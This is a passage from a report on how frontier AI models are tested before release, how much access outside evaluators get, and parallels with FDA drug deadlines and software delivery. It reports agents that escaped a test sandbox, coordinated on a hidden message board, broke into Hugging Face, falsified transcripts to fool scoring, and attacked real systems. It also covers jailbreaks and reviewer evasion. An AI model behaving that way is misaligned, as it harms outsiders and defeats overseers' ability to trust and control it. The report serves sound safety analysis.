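1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%.

OpenAI put much more work into biological risks. It treated the agent as having reached the "High" level for these risks, although it had no definitive evidence of this. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company fixed each problem or decided that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of separate testing. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of attacks and repairs, and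 OpenAI patched them all.

None of this work revealed a serious flaw that US government testers found in the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered two security vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

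CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers. Its team then combined them with an attack on the AI model, and the combination worked about half the time. A software specialist might have dismissed the vulnerabilities, and someone testing only the model could not have seen them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

### The Hugging Face incident

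In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service. They also reached the internet, where they began looking for ways to cheat.

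*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, examined what happened next. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the agents together achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

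Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. A few refused. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the scoring software, but people also rely on these transcripts. The figures are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, covered only the dates that OpenAI had put in scope, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

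An ordinary test, which gives one agent one task, would probably have missed this behaviour. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance of seeing one in 1,000 separate runs would be about 10%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents sharing a service, the chance would be about 86%, and once one agent had started a board, hundreds of others could join it.

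Pre-launch tests would also have missed the main model involved, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had published Sol's system card the same week.

People had seen warning signs, so a missing test was not the only problem. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. But the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of the messages. Staff rebuilt the shared service, testing resumed, and agents set up a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after a security alert on 19 July.

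The agents in this test ran without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what the monitoring had to catch, and it would not know that for the next unfamiliar behaviour.

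### The tests that followed

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI wrote new tests for behaviour like that seen in the incident. In one, a model doing office work meets a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and is supposed to respect it. In another, an automatic reviewer blocks an action, and the model fails if it retries something similar or gets around the reviewer. A third gives the model a browsing task and a simulated message board containing requests that it disclose private information or approve improper access.

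OpenAI also tested whether models caused harm in realistic workplace software, for example by making unauthorised purchases. It ran these tests with and without the rules that customers get by default, which tell the model when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Persisted past a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
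| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed improper instructions on the board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm in workplace software, without confirmation rules | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused harm in workplace software, with confirmation rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra clearly did better than Sol. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them. But in the workplace tests, the confirmation rules had already removed more than half of Sol's failures. Astra's lead shrank from about 15 percentage points to five in the version closest to what customers use.

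OpenAI also described the limits of these results. The warnings test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out protections that would probably stop many of the failures. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% does not estimate how often it would follow such instructions in normal use. A rate of zero also does not establish that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere. Transformer made a similar point about Astra's perfect score on the hacking test with planted targets, because that test essentially recreated the conditions of the known incident.

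Results from UK AISI support this caution. Its simulated hacking challenges also tested whether Astra stayed within the limits of a task, but in a different scenario, and Astra attacked forbidden targets in some runs. In a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke such attacks, it always considered what the task allowed and often went ahead anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies. Astra's improvement on the behaviour OpenAI had learned to look for did not carry over reliably to a related situation.

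### When a test reaches real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had provided the tests.

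Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic found the incidents in late July, the month after it released Mythos 5. The two organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything.

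Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

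The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

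Testing agents is harder to set up than testing answers to questions. A sealed simulation is safer, but a model may recognise it as a simulation. A realistic environment with internet access gives better evidence of how the model will behave, but mistakes can harm outsiders. Testers also often turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one such test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

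More careful preparation would have prevented some of these problems. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have exposed its mistake. OpenAI's problem was harder to prevent, because it had tested its isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

Poor containment can also interrupt testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own after the three incidents it disclosed in July. Such incidents also occur outside these two companies' tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users'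 intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### How long the gap lasts

The companies reply that they have to write a new test only once and then run it on every later model. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI wrote its image tests for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and ran them again on Astra 14 months later. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests and based another test partly on OpenAI's incident, so one company's failure can improve another's testing.

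This is a real saving, and it supports the better-methods explanation for features that companies already know how to test. But the tests become less useful as models become more capable, and they offer little protection to the first people who use a feature that none of them cover.

The wait for a new test varies a lot. OpenAI had its check for voice imitation ready before it offered GPT-4o's speech mode widely, so most customers had no wait. For messages between agents, the delay was almost four months. An agent left the first known message on 12 May 2026, during training, and OpenAI published results from its new tests on 3 September. Anthropic's tests for reckless behaviour in misconfigured exercises came up to eight months after the earliest incident it found.

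Computer use in Anthropic's models is another case where a test came after a release. In February 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quoted the company as saying that newly developed tests had found Claude Opus 4.5, which was already on the market, and Opus 4.6 unusually open to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface.

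These cases can't give a reliable average because they include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The first test may also be inadequate. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with several tests for malicious instructions on web pages, but CAISI still found a way to take control of its systems.

A company can protect customers by holding back a new feature until it has a suitable test, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT Agent without memory. This makes the product somewhat less useful, but it makes a short testing period much easier to defend. With Astra, OpenAI had already noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in Codex contacted one another. Its new measurements left out this behaviour, and it released the model while it was still developing tests for communication between agents.

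## Whether outside evaluators have time to check

Outside evaluators can find gaps in a company's tests that its staff have overlooked or would rather play down. But their work hasn't sped up nearly as much as the companies' own testing. A company can test checkpoints for months and fix its test software before the final version exists, while an outside evaluator can't start until the company provides a model, often only days before launch.

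Software can speed up only part of the work that follows. Evaluators have to adapt their tools to the new model, since a scaffold that suited the last model may understate what the new one can do. They may also have to ask the company about odd results. For example, a model that doesn't answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a hidden instruction to refuse. Evaluators then have to report early enough for the company to fix any problems, and the company may want to check the report for confidential details before publication.

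The automated part can be slower for outsiders too. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to a model, and that a usage cap stops them from running large tests in time. For example, an evaluator limited to 200 million tokens a day would need ten days for a test with 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens each, even if the company could finish it overnight on its own computers.

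Outsiders can build tests before a model arrives, as companies do, but a small organisation may not be able to afford them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 could cost $1 million to $2 million.

### Why the standards ask for 20 business days

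The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for testing most systemic risks with most methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, has the same figure. As quoted by miclchen, it describes 20 days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so an evaluator who already knows a similar model might need less.

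According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Extra time can also help the company, because evaluators who can rerun a test are less likely to overstate a danger.

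Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring companies to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days. They acknowledge that the company may change the model a lot in the four weeks before launch. An evaluator who starts early would therefore also need some time with the final version.

### How long evaluators have had

Most of the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed are much shorter than four weeks. These examples come from miclchen's list:

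| Model | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

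The list leaves out every evaluation of undisclosed length, so it may not be typical of the industry. It also doesn't show a clear decline in access time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, and the longest documented access came a year later, when METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks, but the published dates can't confirm this. The dates are better evidence that outsiders have rarely had the recommended time than that companies have recently cut their access.

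UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. That left five working days at most, a quarter of the standard. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given "fairly short notice" and needed a "very rapid turnaround". The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo worried that this might reflect its awareness of being tested. Checking that would have required different tests, which take time to build.

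Apollo had a similar time limit with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. A small step between models saves an evaluator time only if the old tests still work. This applies even if Opus 4.6, which came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, was not a substantially novel system, as Anthropic could argue. Apollo's decision was more useful to readers than a weak assessment would have been, although it did not delay the launch.

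Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI was unable to verify that the final version of the safeguards worked. The safeguards mattered because OpenAI was about to offer the public a model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task estimated to take an expert 20 hours.

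OpenAI's other evidence for the fix came from its own campaigns with outside red-teamers, which confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. This shows that known attacks no longer worked, but UK AISI might have found a new one, as it had the first time. With ChatGPT Agent, the institute had gone through four rounds of attacks and repairs. For a final check, evaluators need both time and a working copy of the safeguards customers will get, so extra days alone may not have been enough.

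UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's decision caused concern within the institute and the British government. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but it had limited Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test that model.

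What happened in those earlier tests may explain why UK AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Ticong does not report that this was the reason, and the British government said UK AISI still works closely with Anthropic. Whatever the reason, faster testing methods can't explain why an evaluator got no access.

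### How access and information can save time

An evaluator's three days can be worth more or less depending on what the company provides. Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three parts: time, access to the model, and information about it. They describe three depths of model access:

- Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning.
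- Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and fine-tune it on their own data.
- White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal activity, and train it towards any goal they specify.

A company can give outside evaluators information about the model's training data, how it sets up the product, the results of its own tests, and its safeguards. It might only list the safeguards, or it might also give their error rates and let evaluators test them separately.

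Deeper access can save time by making each question more informative. Suppose a model chooses the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, an evaluator with black-box access would have to ask the question about

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500 times.

If the model answers immediately, an evaluator who can see its probabilities can read the 1% from a single response. This saves much less time on a long task, where the model makes hundreds of choices and each affects the next.

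Information from the company also saves time. An evaluator who knows which tests the company has run, and how, doesn't have to repeat them all and can look for what those tests missed. The company's records may explain a strange result that would otherwise take days to investigate.

These savings have limits, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three parts are not really substitutes. A hidden behaviour that shows up in a model's internal activity may be very hard to find by asking the model questions, however many days researchers have. Evaluators also need time to use what they get, so a thousand pages of internal test results won't help much if they arrive three days before launch. More access can make up for less time when it answers a question evaluators already have, but it can also raise new questions that take longer to answer.

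The researchers combine the three parts into access levels. The lowest level gives evaluators black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 business days. Every period in the table above is shorter than that. The researchers think companies could already offer the middle level, with grey-box access and substantial information, without much security risk.

### The companies' reasons for limiting access

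Companies have good reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators deep access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its safeguards will learn how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge could help attackers. Competitors could learn about a model's size and design from its word probabilities. An evaluator who works with several companies might accidentally pass ideas between them. Someone at the company has to manage these risks, often when staff are busy preparing a launch.

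Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, nondisclosure agreements and supervised visits. Evaluators have their own protections too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted level from most of its own staff. Companies can also keep a model on their own computers while evaluators use it.

Most of these objections are to deeper access rather than more time. Extending an evaluator's black-box access from three days to 20 reveals few additional secrets. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and a possible delay to the launch. A company worried about leaks could make up for limited access by giving evaluators longer.

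Companies can also point out that evaluators have contact with them outside the few days before launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led to changes in its safeguards. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems can start faster, much as the company saves time by reusing its tests.

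Anthropic has since gone further and begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also bringing in evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects such evaluators to watch models develop during training and talk directly to staff. If this works as planned, they would no longer first see each model at the last minute.

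Outsiders can also test a model after launch. The EU code requires companies to give some evaluators access for this, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators then have as long as they need and can study the product that customers use. US government testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent this way.

An outside review of Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 shows both the value of extra time and the drawback of waiting. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR (2026) examined the argument with the help of non-public material and concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR has since published an updated version. The criticism concerned Anthropic's reasoning, and an evaluator could easily miss such a problem in three days of running tests. It doesn't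 show that the model was dangerous. The original review came out in May 2026, three months after the launch.

### Reviews that don't depend on a launch

METR has started reviewing whole companies at intervals instead of waiting for each new model. The first review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI.

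METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. Testing a single model before its public launch could not have answered this question, because the answer also depended on each company's monitoring and unreleased models.

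METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, in which its staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews. That is nearly 140 person-days, whereas a team of the same size with three days before a launch would have seven and a half.

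Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has given another reason to move outside testing away from the launch date. He argued that a capable, badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported. The Hugging Face incident is a strong example, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

But periodic reviews can also miss what happens between them. Nearly five months passed between the end of the first review and the start of METR's work at Anthropic. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic released Mythos 5, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR still evaluates some individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A company review can provide background knowledge that makes those evaluations faster, but it can't establish whether a safeguard works in a version built later.

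### How independent the evaluators are

More time would not settle the doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science that Huo reported for NPR in September 2026.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and let it use their models for free. In its first company review, METR was unusually frank about this dependence. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement calls, though leaving out those claims may still have been sound editing. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements.

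The terms still vary between reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's own report. In METR's study of research at Anthropic, the reviewers saw much more, but the company redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on this evidence.

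Paying evaluators would create a different problem, a conflict of interest. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but it acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A firm investing that much has a reason to keep the partnership going, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

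Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people are concerned about AI catastrophes. These critics may suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, while others fear that evaluators' dependence on AI companies makes them too lenient. Either way, it would help if other people could check the evidence.

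Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it may be premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims that an outsider could disprove. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to confirm that those tests show a model is safe. Cotra therefore wants evidence about risk to be public, so that standards don't have to depend on the private judgement of a few evaluators.

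## What faster drug review and faster software release did to safety

AI companies have not been launching frontier models for long enough to show whether less testing beforehand leads to more harm. Medicine and software development have longer records. Researchers have counted how many drugs proved dangerous after regulators approved them close to a deadline, and surveys have tracked how often new software fails.

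### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs, cut to ten after 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

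Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, published a study of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, used for severe risks.

The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. After Carpenter corrected some errors, they were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result.

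A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It adjusted for factors including the disease, the year, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

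### Why bunching is better evidence than average review time

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Checking whether new drugs became more dangerous over that decade would not isolate the effect of shorter reviews. Fees from drug companies also paid for more staff, so the agency may have done as much work in less time. The kinds of drugs companies developed and the monitoring of side effects could have changed too.

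The Canadian study *How safe are new drugs?* found no difference in the share of drugs withdrawn across four five-year periods between 1990 and 2009. However, reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. The study suggested that drug review might have become less strict. The figures could also mean that review became stricter, because better monitoring should have led to more withdrawals if just as many dangerous drugs were being approved. The study concluded that settling the question would require the regulator's internal documents.

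Carpenter's design avoids much of this difficulty by comparing drugs that the same agency reviewed under the same system of deadlines. If approvals cluster just before a deadline, the deadline must have affected the timing of some of them. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and it dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approvals in the sixth month were relatively uncommon. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals in the tenth month became much more common.

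The difference between the groups may understate the effect of rushing, because the FDA would have approved some drugs in those months anyway. Suppose it would normally approve ten drugs in a certain month, but a deadline raises the number to 30. If 5% of the ten ordinary drugs and 20% of the 20 rushed ones later cause serious problems, the rate for the whole group is

(10 × 5% + 20 × 20%) / 30 = 15%.

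### What the FDA's economists disputed

The FDA said it could not reproduce the 2008 results. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were in that group, so the two sides evidently classified approvals differently. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings, but he replied that the FDA had also missed many, and he released the raw data.

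FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged the follow-up study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they reported that the study's data contained clear errors and that it omitted obvious confounding variables, factors that could affect both when the FDA approves a drug and how safe the drug is. After they corrected the data and added plausible controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

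A drug's difficulty could be one such factor. A drug with worrying trial results may take reviewers all the available time and may also be more likely to cause safety problems later. The bunching of approvals shows that the deadline changed their timing, but reviewers did not choose at random which drugs to hurry.

Carpenter and colleagues had tried to address this by also comparing the drugs with ones approved at a similar stage of review before the deadlines existed. The results agreed with their main findings, but using older drugs brings back some of the problems of comparing different periods. The evidence that deadlines changed the FDA's timing is strong, while the evidence that they made drugs more dangerous is suggestive but disputed.

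### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates that had no official importance. They studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved 18.64% of the drugs in December, about two and a half times the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West. Official review deadlines can't explain these surges, because the deadlines differ between countries and run from the date of each application.

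Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times in the same year. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, which suggests they were not harder to judge. US drugs whose submission dates made a decision due in December did not have more reported side effects, so companies were probably not timing their riskiest applications for the holidays.

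This is useful support for Carpenter's findings because it uses different deadlines and a different measure of harm. But a reported side effect may have another cause, and the US result was only marginally significant with the strictest controls. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how much patients gained from getting drugs earlier, so they left open whether the faster approvals did more harm than good.

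These informal deadlines resemble an AI company's launch date more than the FDA's official deadlines do, since the company usually sets the date itself. The drug studies also suggest which work to protect when time is short. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happened at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of warnings and consult outside advisers. Under the deadlines, fewer drugs went to an advisory committee before approval. The group that reviewed OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o was also short of time.

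### How Covid-19 vaccines saved time

ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from a Washington think tank, cites the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of what streamlined regulation can achieve. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main stage of their vaccine trial in late July 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Most of the time saved came from doing work in parallel:

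- Drug companies normally finish one phase of human trials and study the results before starting the next. Vaccine makers overlapped the phases, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined them in one continuous trial.
- Manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments covering much of the financial risk. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown the doses away.
- Regulators began reading data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

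The companies saved time without shrinking the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and roughly half of each group received a placebo. The companies also had to wait until enough participants had caught Covid to show whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer's final analysis included 170 cases, only eight of them among vaccinated people. Cases built up quickly because the virus was spreading widely, and they would build up more slowly in a trial for a rare disease.

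The FDA also required at least half of the participants to be followed for at least two months after their last dose. This follow-up could not be sped up, but it was shorter than the six months the agency wanted for full approval. The emergency authorisation was therefore based on less evidence about delayed effects, although the trials continued afterwards.

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. In April 2021, US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among about 6.8 million people who had received it. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, so at the same rate, the chance of seeing even one case there was about 2%. The six cases had appeared within two weeks of vaccination, so the trial would have needed far more participants to detect the disorder, and following the same people for longer would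 hardly have helped.

AI companies similarly overlap work when they build tests before a model is ready, but they can be as sure of the model's safety as before only if they still collect as much evidence.

### Fast and stable software teams

The best-known evidence on software comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on nearly 5,000 responses. DORA measures throughput by how often teams release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly teams recover from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need urgent repair and the share that are unplanned fixes.

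Software teams can release quickly without failing more often. DORA sorted respondents into seven types of team, and the two best types, about 40% of the sample, combined above-average speed with low instability. Another 7% worked on teams that released slowly and still failed often. DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

This is good evidence that a fast team can also be reliable, but it doesn't show that a team can speed up without becoming less reliable. The best teams may be fast and stable because they have better tools and more skilled staff. If a struggling team copied only their release schedule, it could have more failures.

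### What happened as AI wrote more code

The spread of AI coding tools is better evidence of what happens when teams change how they work. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability. RedMonk (2025), a software industry analyst firm, also highlighted this problem.

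Google Cloud (2025) explained that making more changes leads to instability when a team lacks strong automated testing and fast feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised that speed improved first. Teams are always under pressure to move faster, he said, "and then stability kind of comes second".

The surveys have serious limits. DORA asks people to estimate their own failure rates, and its report cites a METR study in which developers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. DORA also compares different people at one moment instead of following the same teams over time. Its measure of AI adoption includes trust in AI as well as use. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never let AI work as an agent, so the results may not apply to teams that now rely on agents.

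Google also sells AI coding tools. So do GitHub and GitLab, which Kim and Harvey (2025) listed among the research partners in *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, a talk about the report. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about the reported benefits of AI. The finding on instability is easier to trust because it does not help any of these companies sell their products.

CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, analysed more than 28 million automated runs, so this newer evidence doesn't depend on people's memories. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, reported that average throughput had risen by 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams. Many of the others were writing more code without getting more of it to customers.

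Faster work can also cause more failures in total, even if each change is as reliable as before. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them, or 50, fail. If it doubles the number of changes, it will have 100 failures at the same rate, and it would have to cut the rate to 2.5% to stay at 50. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as its developers used AI, and the company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

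### When a quick repair is enough

Software teams can often tolerate failures because they can undo them. In DORA's survey, about 57% of respondents said their teams usually restored service within a day. Whether the same reasoning works for AI models depends on how much harm remains after the repair:

total harm = number of faults × (harm per day × days until repair + lasting harm).

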